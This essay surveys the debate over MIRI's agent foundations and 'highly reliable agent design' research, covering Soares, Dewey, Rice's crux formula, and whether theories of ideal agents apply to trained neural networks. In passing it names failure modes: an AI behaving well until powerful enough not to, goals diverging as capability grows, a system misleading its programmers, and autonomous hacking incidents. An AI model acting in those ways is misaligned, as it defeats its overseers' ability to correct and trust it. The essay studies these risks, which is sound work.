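2. People can build an AGI without knowing how to give it the goal they want.
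3. Today's concepts of "optimisation" and "aiming" are too muddled for anyone to choose its goal precisely enough.
4. Testing won't make up for the muddle.
5. Work on simplified problems about ideal agents can clear up enough of the muddle before AGI arrives, and other work probably can't.

It follows that anyone who wants AGI to be safe should give this work very high priority.

Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, accepted the claim about power and correction but doubted much of the rest. He explained why in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) is the part of MIRI's 2014 agenda that includes most of the puzzles. Soares replied in the comments that if an AGI design has a serious flaw, he expects the system will most likely just not work. Another likely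 outcome, he said, is that the system is so obviously misaligned that its developers know not to deploy it. The remaining danger comes from flaws that leave a system capable and seemingly well behaved, and Soares gives no estimate of how common those are.

Soares uses evolution to argue that people can build an AGI without knowing how to aim it. Evolution produced human brains with no model guiding the process. It selected for passing on genes, but humans use their intelligence to get video games, ice cream and birth control. Soares's premise has held up well, since AI companies have made neural networks far more capable without a theory of how the networks reason. But it also weakens the case for studying ideal agents, because developers who can do without such a theory may ignore one when researchers produce it.

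The evidence that today's concepts are muddled is mostly that Soares himself struggles to explain them. He notes that nobody needs to fear a takeover by Deep Blue or AlphaGo, however much computing power they have, because they reason only about a chessboard or a Go board. Some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. It can't mean that the system's hypotheses literally include the true universe, because ancient humans reasoned well without suspecting that equations describe nature. Soares can't say why a hunter-gatherer's idea of a forest full of spirits counts as a picture of reality when a chess program's model of the board doesn't.

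That is a real gap in understanding, but people can often do things they can't define. Farmers bred better cattle for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. They managed it because they could learn from bad results and try again. How much this gap matters therefore depends on how far developers can rely on testing.

Soares gives the example of a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. They used a genetic algorithm, which varies designs and keeps the better ones, to create a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. One of the resulting circuits did not use the capacitors that a human engineer would have used. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If the researchers had tested their algorithm only on a simulated board without radio waves, they would never have discovered this possibility. Soares concludes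 that testing is essential but not sufficient, and that developers also need to understand how the search works.

The experiment shows that a search can exploit something its designers forgot. But it is awkward evidence for the value of idealised mathematics. The trick came to light because the experiment used a real board, and a theorem about ideal wires and capacitors would have left out the radio waves, as the designers did.

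Dewey was more confident that there would be early warnings. He argued that if a lack of theory leaves developers open to many unknown problems, some of those problems will probably appear in weaker systems first, and researchers who are watching for them can then develop the theory. He granted that some failures would come without warning. For example, a system might behave well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to.

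The last premise is the weakest. In 2018 Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion in time. He was announcing new research directions, and two years later he judged that the push they were part of had largely failed. He also admitted that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with little to demonstrate. Dewey thought that if AI systems could learn to reason from human examples and feedback, MIRI's kind of theory would add little. Someone can therefore accept the premises about danger and confusion and still doubt that ideal agents are the best thing to study.

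### Cannonballs and the Moon

Yudkowsky explained this kind of research in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world where people have aeroplanes but neither calculus nor Newtonian mechanics. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket whose nose points at the Moon won't get there. Alfonso expects the pilot to keep the Moon in view and steer towards it.

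Beth's institute studies how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it keeps circling a perfectly round, airless Earth. She calls this the "tiling positions" problem, a name that alludes to the tiling agents of the Löbian obstacle. Her colleagues also work on "logical undiscreteness", which stands for logical uncertainty, by adding up ever smaller vectors, as in the beginnings of calculus. Alfonso objects that nobody will fire a spaceplane from a cannon and that no pilot will ever run short of tiny vectors. Beth answers that he is drawing "much too straight a line" between her mathematics and future rockets. She says anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

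The cannonball analogy is a good answer to the common objection that we can dismiss the agent puzzles just because no real AI will look like FairBot. A cannonball orbiting an airless planet looks very little like a rocket, but someone who understands why it stays up has understood much of what a flight to the Moon requires.

However, readers side with Beth partly because they know, as she doesn't, that the same mechanics governs cannonballs, moons and rockets. Newton published his laws in 1687 and checked them against the motions of the Moon and the planets, so engineers had long known this when they launched the first satellite in 1957. Nobody knows whether any comparable laws govern proof-searching programs, people and trained neural networks alike. Yudkowsky acknowledges this by having Beth say that solving the cannonball problem might teach her institute something fundamental, and then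 add, "Or maybe not!" MIRI had also admitted, in an earlier essay with the same analogy, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, that choosing calculus and gravitation is easy only with hindsight.

Beth's point that an expert would find the cannonball problem easy also doesn't hold for every skill. People regularly hand over companies to successors cleverer than themselves without having solved the Löbian obstacle. Many choose badly, and a defender of the research could say that a bad choice would be unacceptable with AGI.

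Two further parts of the story need separate arguments when applied to AGI. One is the claim that steering will fail. Beth warns that fins may stop working high up, and the reader knows this is because fins push against air and space has none. The corresponding claim is that humans will lose the ability to correct an AI once it becomes capable enough, but Yudkowsky doesn't argue for that in the dialogue.

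The other is the size of the target. Beth says any plan without a rigorous argument has roughly a 0% chance of landing softly on the Moon, and that her institute is trying to get above zero. This makes sense for the Moon, which is small and far away. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose approach Dewey preferred, thinks what humans want is a much larger target. In a passage Dewey quotes, Christiano writes that an AI needs only "the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. He compares acceptable behaviour to a massive crater around the ideal. A system that lands anywhere in the crater will ask its users what to do and won't manipulate them, so it will eventually get to the right place. If he is right, developers could succeed with much rougher methods than Beth allows.

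### Soares's reply to Dewey

Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for HRAD, but fell back on the simple argument that developers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor mistakes may lead to catastrophe. Soares called this a decent summary but said he would describe the mistakes differently. He worries that a choice that looks small early in the design can make the finished system extremely hard to align.

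He compared this to a decision about the programming language C in the early 1970s. A program needs a way to find where a piece of text ends. It can store the length in front of the text, or it can put a zero after the last character and read until it reaches the zero. C uses the zero. If the zero is missing, or if a program copies a long text into a space meant for a short one, the program reads or writes past the end, in memory that holds something else. Attackers have exploited such errors for decades, and too much software now depends on the convention for anyone to change it.

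The comparison supports Soares's point about early choices, but it is weaker evidence about how to avoid bad ones. BCPL, an ancestor of C, stored the length of each string, so the designers of C knew the alternative and chose what seemed more convenient. Their choice did not come from confusion about text, and a deeper theory of computation might have helped them less than a few years of attacks on their software.

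Soares also explained why MIRI studied logical uncertainty. Any system that thinks realistically about the physical world, he said, will be unsure of some facts because it hasn't observed them, and of others because it hasn't had time to work them out. He argued that developers need a broad understanding of how such a system reasons to make sure it pursues the intended goals. MIRI's researchers didn't have in mind a particular accident that understanding logical uncertainty would prevent.

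Dewey found this puzzling, because Soares had just said that MIRI often focuses on failures that are easy to foresee, and he asked for an example of a failure that some HRAD topic would address. Soares listed several kinds of failure that shape MIRI's choices. A system may look for extreme solutions that nobody intended. Its goal may match the intended one while the system is weak but diverge from it as the system grows stronger. It may also have a reason to mislead its programmers. But he said there usually isn't a simple link between one research problem and one failure. MIRI expects a better understanding of, say, counterfactual reasoning (reasoning about what would happen if an agent acted differently) to help with many failures at once.

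General understanding often does work like this. A mechanic who knows how engines work can deal with faults that no manual lists. But it is hard to tell whether research of this kind is succeeding. If a theory is meant to fix one particular fault, engineers can see whether the fault goes away, but it is much less clear what would count against a theory that is meant to help a little with everything. A participant in the same discussion suggested a partial test. Researchers could try to use MIRI's theory to explain how systems like AlphaGo might fail, since AlphaGo has to judge positions without calculating every continuation, which is a kind of logical uncertainty.

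Kaj Sotala offered a more encouraging comparison than the one with C. When several processes in a computer work on the same data, they may overwrite each other's changes or wait for each other forever. Programmers find such errors very hard to reason about, so computer scientists developed temporal logics, in which one can state exactly that a process that asks for a resource will eventually get it. These logics don't help with memory use or screen design, but they make one part of the programmer's problem much easier. Sotala thought that a mature HRAD theory might do the same for one part of an AGI. The comparison assumes that an AGI, like an ordinary program, will have parts that can be described by such exact statements.

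### Turing, Shannon, Bayes and the theories nobody remembers

Soares named Turing, Shannon and Bayes as examples of the basic theory he had in mind. *MIRI's Approach* illustrates this with the history of computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine must be a hoax, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move necessarily follows from another. There was a person inside, but Poe was wrong about what machines could do. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfect chess if it had time to examine every line of play, which no computer has. Deep Blue used heuristics and approximations to beat the world champion nearly half a century later, but its programmers still relied on the idea of searching a tree of moves. Soares thinks that anyone who knew only as much as Poe wasn't ready to write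 a chess program.

Shannon had a clear definition of success because the rules of chess define checkmate. Alignment researchers lack an equally clear definition for a safe AGI, and finding one is a large part of the problem.

Probability theory is closer to what MIRI hopes for. Under Bayes's rule, evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis by multiplying it, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. An engineer who knows this can look for hypotheses that a system has given zero probability and find out in advance what it will never learn, even if the system is nowhere near a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Soares concedes that researchers could probably have got quite far with neural networks without probability theory, but he thinks they would have found it harder to make their algorithms reliable.

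Dewey replied to the precedents with a counterexample, AIXI, which is very close to HRAD. He hadn't found any case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system, from AIXI or anything like it, had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real system. Soares answered that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already had. Two years earlier, he had claimed more influence for it, writing in *MIRI's Approach* that DeepMind's founders named Shane Legg's thesis, which builds on AIXI, as one of four signs that the time was ripe to start work on AGI. If so, a theory of ideal agents did affect real AI research, but by encouraging people to build AGI, which is not the help MIRI wanted to give.

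A list of great theories can't show how often theorising works, because people remember the successes and forget the rest. In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are knotted rings of swirling ether. The mathematics was beautiful, and able people worked on the idea for years. They learned nothing true about atoms from it, though their work started the study of knots. To judge MIRI's chances from history, one would have to count failures like Thomson's as well as successes like Shannon's, and none of the defenders has done so. Dewey, who wrote that basic science seems to have an outstanding record of uncovering important truths, didn't count the failures either.

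The precedents also differ in whether the theory came first. Turing described a universal computer before anyone had built one, which supports MIRI's plan to work out the theory first. But Shannon developed his theory of communication decades after telegraphs and telephones came into use. Soares's favourite example from physics is James Clerk Maxwell, who put the laws of electromagnetism into a few lines. Soares says Maxwell did this by reading hundreds of pages of Michael Faraday's laboratory notes. This example supports studying existing AI systems first at least as well as it supports MIRI's approach.

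*How theory can help AI safety*, another defence of agent foundations, makes a more modest claim. It predicts results like those about slow algorithms in computer science, rather than a theory from which engineers can directly calculate a safe design. A programmer who learns that a program's running time grows with the cube of its input's size will often rewrite the program without calculating any running times. Developers might similarly learn from a theorem that a certain training method has a real chance of producing correctable agents, or almost none. Such a result would clearly matter for safety, but it would have to be about training methods, and none of the five puzzles is about those.

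### Rice's three cases and one formula

By 2020 the two sides had argued about HRAD for years without agreeing on what they disagreed about. Issa Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, tried to find out. Rice considered only the strong view that HRAD is the most important kind of technical alignment research, and found three different cases for it:

- *Clearer thinking.* Researchers only need to become much less confused about things like logical uncertainty. Even a rough theory would be enough.
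- *Building.* Researchers need a theory of rationality so precise that people could use it to construct an AGI from the ground up, by whatever method is safest.
- *Predicting.* Researchers need a theory so precise that, given any agent at all, including an opaque neural network, it tells them roughly what the agent will do.

Rice took the distinction between building and predicting from Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, and put it in logical terms. Let $P(x)$ mean that people can understand and predict how the agent $x$ will act. Someone who wants to build needs only $\exists x\,P(x)$, that this holds for at least one agent, while someone who wants to predict needs $\forall x\,P(x)$, that it holds for every agent. The claim that no theory could ever describe a giant neural network is a strong objection in the predicting case, but it doesn't apply to the building case, because nobody there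 has to use a neural network.

Rice then combined the three cases into a formula for the whole dispute:

$$A \wedge \big(B \vee (C \wedge D) \vee E\big)$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or", and the letters stand for five claims:

- $A$: safety research on machine learning is not promising.
- $B$: even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AGI.
- $C$: people can find a precise theory of rationality.
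- $D$: people can use such a theory to help align AGI.
- $E$: people can find a precise theory that predicts the behaviour of arbitrary agents.

Suppose a researcher has given up on machine-learning safety, so she accepts $A$. She thinks that rough theories don't help ($B$ is false), and that a precise theory exists ($C$ is true) but would be too slow to apply to any real system ($D$ is false). She still has to decide whether $E$ is true before she can say whether HRAD deserves priority.

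| $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $D$ | $E$ | Is HRAD the priority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | either | either | either | yes |
| true | false | true | true | either | yes |
| true | false | true | false | true | yes |
| true | false | true | false | false | no |
| false | either | either | either | either | no |

The formula shows why the debate kept repeating itself. A critic could refute $C$ when the other person had only ever relied on $B$. It also shows how much depends on $A$, which isn't about ideal agents. Two people could agree about every puzzle and still disagree about HRAD because one is more optimistic about machine-learning safety.

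However, the formula omits whether studying ideal agents is a good way to get an imprecise theory. $B$ is only the claim that such a theory would help. One commenter under the post strongly favoured deconfusion but wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. They could accept both $A$ and $B$ and still reject HRAD. $E$ has a similar gap, since the formula also omits whether developers could use a predictive theory in time.

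Another commenter proposed starting with all the research that mainstream AI researchers will have finished by the time they can build an AGI, then asking for the smallest amount of extra research that would let them build an aligned one. By this test, HRAD is worth doing if it is probably part of that extra research, even a small part. This fits the claim that agent puzzles are necessary but not sufficient, which none of Rice's three cases quite expresses.

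Rice and Manheim (2022) turned the post into a paper, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, and added a weaker case they call *incidental utility*. In this case, HRAD teaches people something relevant to safety, whether or not it is the best thing to work on. Their example is Wei Dai, who argued that decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might fail. They keep this case out of the formula because it supports a different conclusion, so showing that HRAD isn't the top priority doesn't refute it.

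The formula gained one more condition, that AI safety matters in the first place. Some people, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, reject that condition, so the rest of the formula makes no difference to them. Pinker argues that anyone competent enough to build an advanced AI would also be competent enough to test it.

Rice and Manheim also quote a defender of the predicting case, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who is working towards such a theory and considers the case "both sufficient and true". In 2020 Rice had mostly attributed the case to critics' ideas of what MIRI wanted. Wentworth uses "predict" in a limited sense. Quantum mechanics determines in principle how a gas behaves, but physicists need statistical mechanics to work out anything useful about it, and he wants a theory that does the same for agents.

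One objection in the paper applies even to incidental utility. Wei Dai worried that a better understanding of agency might speed up AGI more than it helps with safety, and gave this as a reason he had stopped working on decision theory. If he is right, work on a puzzle could be relevant to safety and still do harm. Rice and Manheim don't try to settle any of this, but they report wide agreement that the field should pursue several approaches at once.

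### Research without a true theory of rationality

Researchers can study ideal agents without believing that there is a correct theory of rationality for mathematicians to find. Demski, who works on agent foundations, writes in a passage that Rice and Manheim quote, "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world", and he says the same about decision theory and intelligence. He does this work because he is still confused even after giving up the idea of a true theory. He also thinks AI safety looks fairly hopeless while researchers are so confused about the things that words like "agency" describe.

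This kind of progress doesn't require a final theory. Biologists still disagree about what a species is, and perhaps no definition will fit every organism. But since Darwin they have stopped looking for the fixed essence of each species, and that alone saves them from many mistakes. In Rice's terms, Demski relies on $B$, so the objection that good reasoning is too messy for a precise theory doesn't defeat his argument. He hasn't given up on precision either, since he expects that people will eventually be able to build agents from the ground up.

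A different objection to his position comes from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, who holds that imprecise theories are no basis for building things several steps away from them, and an AGI made by machine learning would be at least two steps away from a theory of ideal agents. It is also hard to tell when work like Demski's has succeeded, because becoming less confused has no clear endpoint like finding a proof. Researchers have to rely on a feeling of clarity, which can be wrong, or wait to see whether people who have learned the new concepts make fewer mistakes with real systems.

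## Do results about ideal agents carry over to trained neural networks?

No trained neural network meets the assumptions of the theorems about AIXI or FairBot, so those theorems aren't guaranteed to hold for one. They may still be useful as approximations, just as astronomers can predict eclipses by treating planets as perfect spheres. But astronomers know how large an error their simplification can cause, and nobody knows this for theorems about agents. For years researchers could do little more than draw analogies between intelligence and things that other sciences study, and guess which analogy was right. More recently, some have trained networks to test whether results about ideal agents carry over.

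### Momentum and fitness

In September 2018, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo named one side of this argument *realism about rationality*, a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness", according to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*.

Momentum is mass times velocity for both a tennis ball and a moon. Evolutionary fitness is just as important to biologists, but they can't write down a short formula for an animal's fitness. A white coat that helps a hare in snow may kill it in a forest, so a full account of the hare's fitness would have to describe its body, genes and surroundings.

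Ngo thought that people who see intelligence as being like momentum will find it natural to expect an ideal decision theory, to expect an AGI to be an "agent", and to think that contradictory preferences are bad even when nobody can say what harm they do. He didn't claim that all these ideas were false, but he doubted the mindset because human and animal intelligence is messy, and so are neural networks, the closest copy of it anyone has made. He admitted that humans cope well with many tasks that evolution never prepared them for, which suggests that something more general lies under the mess. But animals can also thrive in new habitats, and that doesn't make fitness any easier to formalise.

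By 2020 Ngo preferred to frame the disagreement as one about how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AGIs that people are worried about. This is clearer, because someone can believe that perfect reasoners obey neat laws and still doubt that the first AGI will be anywhere near perfect.

Abram Demski thought that Ngo had picked a poor example. Fitness belongs to the theory of evolution, which is a very good theory, and biologists have built further theories on it, such as the one that explains why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. Some of this work is exact. If offspring inherit a trait unchanged, the *Price equation* gives the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next:

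$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is the trait, $w$ is the number of surviving young, and a bar means an average. Suppose half the rabbits in a valley have thick fur ($z = 1$) and half have thin fur ($z = 0$). The thick-furred rabbits leave three surviving young each and the others leave one. The covariance of $w$ and $z$ is 0.5 and the average number of young is 2, so the share of thick-furred rabbits rises by $0.5/2 = 0.25$, from 0.5 to 0.75.

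A theory of agents might state exactly what an agent will do given its beliefs and goals. Developers could apply it to a trained network only if they could measure that network's beliefs and goals.

### How errors build up between a theory and a machine

Rohin Shah wanted to replace the question of whether rationality is "real" with the question of whether a theory of it could be precise enough to build on. People make complicated things in layers. A programmer who writes `x + y` in Python can rely on getting the sum. In C, the same line may go wrong if the sum is too big for the memory that holds it, so the programmer has to remember that danger, but still doesn't need to know how the chip does the addition. Engineers got from logic gates to search engines this way, though nobody could explain a search engine in terms of gates alone. Shah doubted that imprecise theories could support an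 AGI several steps away.

This works only if each layer almost never fails. If a design relies on ten claims that each have an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. If it relies on a thousand claims that each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is about 99.9%.

Shah guessed that no theory of rationality would be precise enough to carry over to trained neural networks. A rough theory can still support conclusions close to its own subject. For example, doctors don't need an equation for bacterial fitness to see that overusing antibiotics will favour resistant bacteria. He was more hopeful about equally rough ideas in machine-learning safety because they are directly about the systems people train.

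Someone objected that security engineers look for an argument that depends on few assumptions, each very likely, rather than accumulating accurate predictions or relying on a detailed model of the attacker. Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. The shutdown problem shows how hard that can be, since a neural network has no line of code that an engineer could check to see whether it maximises a fixed utility function.

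A commenter on *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, apparently David Manheim, Rice's later co-author, raised a different objection. He argued that a precise theory loses some precision each time it is carried up a level. Physicists can move from quantum theory to Newton's laws because they know how much precision they are giving up. Economists, he thought, can use the incorrect model of people as perfectly rational because they have some idea of how wrong it is. Behavioural economics describes people more accurately, but its errors are harder to measure, so economists struggle to work out what it implies for a whole market.

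An engineer who knows that her estimate of a load may be up to 20% too low can build the bridge to hold 25% more than the estimate. If she had a more accurate estimate but no idea of its error, she couldn't choose a margin. By this standard, the trouble with the agent puzzles is that they come with no estimate of how wrong they are about a neural network, not that they are idealised.

### Could intelligence have its own Newton?

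Ngo later changed his mind. In a comment under an article by Alex Altair (2025), *Agent foundations*, he wrote that his position had moved "dramatically" and that he now basically endorsed something close to the realism he had once criticised. He even wanted researchers to treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In August 2026, in *What just happened?*, his retrospective on AI alignment, Ngo argued that agent foundations was the only part of the field that consistently aimed at deep scientific progress. (*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes agent foundations as an attempt to state rigorously what words like "intelligence", "agency" and "optimisation" mean.)

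A commenter under the retrospective agreed that much recent safety work was bad but didn't see why agent foundations was better. The commenter thought that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those in physics, so any such theory would need absurd simplifications, and that even a closer study of human intelligence looked more relevant. The reply was that the best theories are so simple that almost nobody could have imagined them in advance. Its examples were Newton's $F = ma$, Darwin's single idea that explained so much about living things, Turing's work on computation, and the work of Pascal, Fermat and von Neumann on rational choice. A subject that really is too messy for a simple theory therefore looks the same from the outside as one that nobody understands yet.

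This is a good reason not to treat the messiness of neural networks as proof that no theory exists, but it doesn't show that one does. If the two kinds of subject look the same from outside, the messiness of intelligence is very weak evidence either way, and we need to know how often messy subjects have turned out to be simple. The reply conceded that some fields are still not understood, but it didn't try to count them.

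Other commenters said that hardly anyone has tried to find a physics-like theory of intelligence, compared with the effort that has gone into deep learning, so the lack of one is weak evidence against it. They also said that Aristotle's physics, though often ridiculed, is a correct approximation for objects moving through air or water near the Earth's surface. This example could be used against both sides. A theory fitted to today's language models may be right about them and fail for later systems, as Aristotle's physics failed outside its domain. But people built boats and aqueducts without Newton's physics, so engineers may not always need a more general theory.

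An older argument for realism is that a theory of intelligence can describe the whole space of possible minds, which may be simple even if each mind in it is complicated. For example, computer scientists can prove that any method that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items needs at least a certain number of comparisons. The proof covers programs that nobody has written yet, but it won't find a bug in a particular program. A developer with a particular network wants to know about the bugs in that network.

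One of the more sceptical participants in the 2026 discussion had worked on agent foundations himself. He said the paper on FairBot credits him with its main result, which suggests he is Vladimir Slepnev. He didn't think this research had much connection to aligning the AIs that companies are developing now. He called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and left it to others to decide whether it deserves money.

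### When infinite computing power is harmless

AIXI has unlimited computing power, and so does a FairBot that searches through every proof. Machine learning theorists routinely make similar assumptions, and some are harmless.

In the 1990s Radford Neal studied neural networks with random weights and let the number of units in the hidden layer grow to infinity. Each unit adds a small, independent random amount to the output, so the total approaches a bell curve as the number of units grows. This makes the infinitely wide network easier to analyse than a real one. The difference between the two shrinks as the real network gets wider. With a hundred times as many units, the usual bound on the error is ten times smaller. Someone who wants to know what an untrained network's outputs look like can therefore use the infinite case and know roughly how large the error could be.

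The same assumption can make a theory unsuitable for a different question. In the best-known theory of how infinitely wide networks learn, each hidden unit barely changes during training. But a real network becomes useful largely because its hidden units come to respond to things like edges, faces or the subject of a sentence. The theory leaves out that change, so it can't be used to study which concepts a network will learn.

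Singular learning theory lies somewhere between these cases. It describes a learner that weighs up every possible setting of a network's weights after seeing $n$ examples. When $n$ is large, the learner prefers whichever region of settings has the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $L$ is the average error per example and $\lambda$ measures how complex the region is. Suppose a simple region has $L = 0.50$ and $\lambda = 5$, and a complex one has $L = 0.49$ and $\lambda = 50$. With 10,000 examples the simple region scores about 5,046 and the complex one about 5,360, so the learner prefers the simple one. With 100,000 examples the scores are about 50,058 and 49,576, and the learner switches to the complex one. This could matter for safety, because a network might suddenly change how it solves a task partway through training.

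But the formula leaves out terms that become unimportant only as $n$ grows, and real networks have enormous numbers of weights and are trained on finite data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that this limits how far the theory applies to real networks, even though the mathematics is sound. It recommends treating the useful experiments in this area as loosely inspired by thermodynamics rather than as confirmation of the theory. In Manheim's terms, the idealisation may be fine, but nobody yet knows how large the error is.

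Assuming unlimited computing power is more of a problem when the question is how to make a capable AI safe. Donald Hobson pointed out in the discussion of Altair's article that with infinite computing power you could design an aeroplane wing without training anything, by running a fluid simulator on every possible shape. He added that an empty Python prompt is, in a sense, already a correctable AI, since it does exactly what you type. He felt that this picture was missing something but found it hard to say what.

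I think most engineers would say that idealised agents leave out the limits on computation. Nobody has enough computing power to search every option, so developers train a network to find good ones by shortcuts that the developers didn't choose and can't easily read. Much of the danger lies in those shortcuts, so an idealised agent that never needs them is a poor guide to a trained network made up almost entirely of them.

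The assumption is still useful for other questions. AIXI's unlimited computing power is not a problem if someone only wants a definition of perfect performance to measure other agents against. Some people in the field also want to move beyond unlimited power. Among the agent puzzles, the bounded version of FairBot comes closest to what Manheim asked for, because it connects the ideal result to programs with a limited search. A defender of agent foundations has objected to critics who define the field by its perfect predictors and agents that know their own source code. He considers removing such assumptions a major goal of the field.

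### Altair's case for working without experiments

Altair has worked on agent foundations for more than three years and has never felt that what he needed next was an experiment, even though nobody knows how large the errors are and experiments seem the obvious way to find out. He thinks people who suggest them misunderstand his work. When they ask which experiments he plans, it feels to him as if they were asking why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He reads mathematics books, paces around thinking, and tries to state and prove theorems, but his work isn't pure mathematics, because he is trying to understand something in the real world.

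His first reason is that the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and building one to study it could be fatal. He says today's models can't stand in for them because they don't display the phenomenon. Second, he thinks researchers already have enough information about agents, after decades of living among them, but don't yet understand it. He believes people in Charles Babbage's day could have worked out the theory of computation without knowing anything about transistors, if they had needed to, although chemists couldn't have worked out the nature of matter by thinking about everyday objects.

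The longest reply came from a now-anonymous commenter who described themselves as an outsider to AI safety. They mainly objected that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, there are a million similar-looking models that don't, and that we can only tell them apart by testing them against reality. The critic added that admirers of elegant mathematics tend to forget its failures and to take their success stories from physics. If they had started from sociology, or from investors trying to pick successful companies, they might expect elegant equations to mislead them.

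The critic also pointed out that Altair does have agents to study. Humans are generally intelligent and somewhat agentic, and language models are easy to test. If his theory doesn't apply to either, the critic saw little reason to expect it to apply to an AGI. Nate Soares expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of mismatched parts with no clearly separate goal. A theory that leaves out humans because they are too messy would probably have to leave out those minds too. I find this the hardest objection to answer, because it accepts MIRI's own picture of AGI. The critic wanted to know in which respects people and AI systems behave like ideal agents, and I find it hard to see how anyone could learn that without studying them.

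The commenter aysja defended thinking from first principles. Einstein reached relativity by imagining trains and clocks, Turing invented his machines on paper, and Schrödinger argued that genes must be stored in an irregular crystal before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Most theories fail, aysja added, but so do most experiments. The critic replied that scientists then tested these ideas and threw out the bad ones. This is true of relativity and Schrödinger's crystal, but less so of Turing's work, because his theorem didn't need an experiment.

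Altair's main precedent is Turing, who he wrote had worked out the theory of computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this. One recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was working on David Hilbert's question in pure mathematics of whether a mechanical procedure can decide which statements are provable. The theory turned out to suit computers later. Altair admitted that he wasn't confident of his version. If the commenters are right, Turing's work is an example of pure mathematics that happened to be useful, and the critic had just warned against relying on such examples.

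Even if Altair's account of Turing's case were exactly right, agency may not be like computation. Mateusz Bagiński, who was largely persuaded by the article, suggested that studying agency might be more like studying complex systems, where surprising measurements often come before the theory that explains them. For example, biologists noticed that an animal's energy use grows roughly as the 3/4 power of its mass, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and others later derived this rule from the way blood vessels branch, and they probably would not have looked for a derivation without the earlier measurements.

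Altair's replies were more moderate than his article. He had used "experiments" to mean things like training a network, not all contact with reality, and he said he constantly worried about whether his assumptions were realistic. He didn't have a theory to test yet, and wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more years. When another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory and asked for predictions, Altair said he was trying to produce a theory that can make testable predictions "about current and near-future systems".

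That is hard to reconcile with his claim that current systems don't display what he is studying. If the finished theory will make predictions about these systems, experiments on them must eventually be relevant to it, and some might help him choose between unfinished versions now. His claim also soon became less plausible. A year later, in the discussion of his retrospective, Ngo could mention "all the autonomous hacking incidents" and expect every reader to have heard of them. Those AI systems may still lack something he is studying, but they act in the world and pursue goals over many steps.

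### World models and belief states in trained networks

Showell said in 2025 that agent foundations had persistently failed to connect its ideal models with real systems. Attempts to connect them have had mixed results.

One of the loosest connections concerns the theory behind AIXI. Cole Wyeth reported in the same discussion that he had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at continuing sequences drawn from the universal distribution, in which the outputs of short programs are common and those of long ones are rare. Apparently they were, without special training for the task. He also mentioned a finding by Peter Bloem, which he hadn't looked into yet, that training a network on similar computer-generated sequences first makes it better at predicting ordinary text. Wyeth called the connection "very loose". He did make his prediction beforehand, but plenty of people who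 didn't know the theory would have guessed that a good predictor of text can spot simple patterns, and the result gives no reason to change how anyone makes a model safe.

Jonathan Richens and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, where the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state. The agent gets goals made of several steps, such as reaching one state and then another. If it does nearly as well as possible on all goals up to a certain length, anyone can work out the environment's probabilities just from the agent's choices.

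The method works like offering the agent bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. You let the agent choose between two goals for 100 pulls, which are to make the door open more than $k$ times or to make it open at most $k$ times. A competent agent will choose "more" when $k$ is 50 and "at most" when $k$ is 90. It switches at about 70, so you can estimate the probability from where it switches. The estimate gets more accurate as the goals get longer. The argument fails for an agent that only plans one step ahead, which may need no model of the world at all.

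The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside, so it could apply to a neural network, which is the generality realists hope for. But it assumes the agent is competent at every goal of a given length, and real systems are good at some goals and very bad at others. Richens and colleagues tested the method on small simulated agents that didn't fully meet this assumption, and it still recovered better models from agents that could handle longer goals. Researchers had already found signs of world models inside some large networks before the theorem appeared, so it mostly explains why such models should be there. An auditor might one day use the theorem to find out what a system believes, but only if the system is reliable enough to bet consistently.

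Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) came closest to a real prediction, in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*. They used computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction that physicists developed. In a simple example, a machine moves between three hidden states and prints a letter at each step, and you see only the letters. To predict the letters as well as possible, you need to track the probability that the machine is in each state. Those three probabilities add up to 1, so you can draw them as a point in a triangle. Each new letter moves the point, and for some machines the points you can reach form a fractal.

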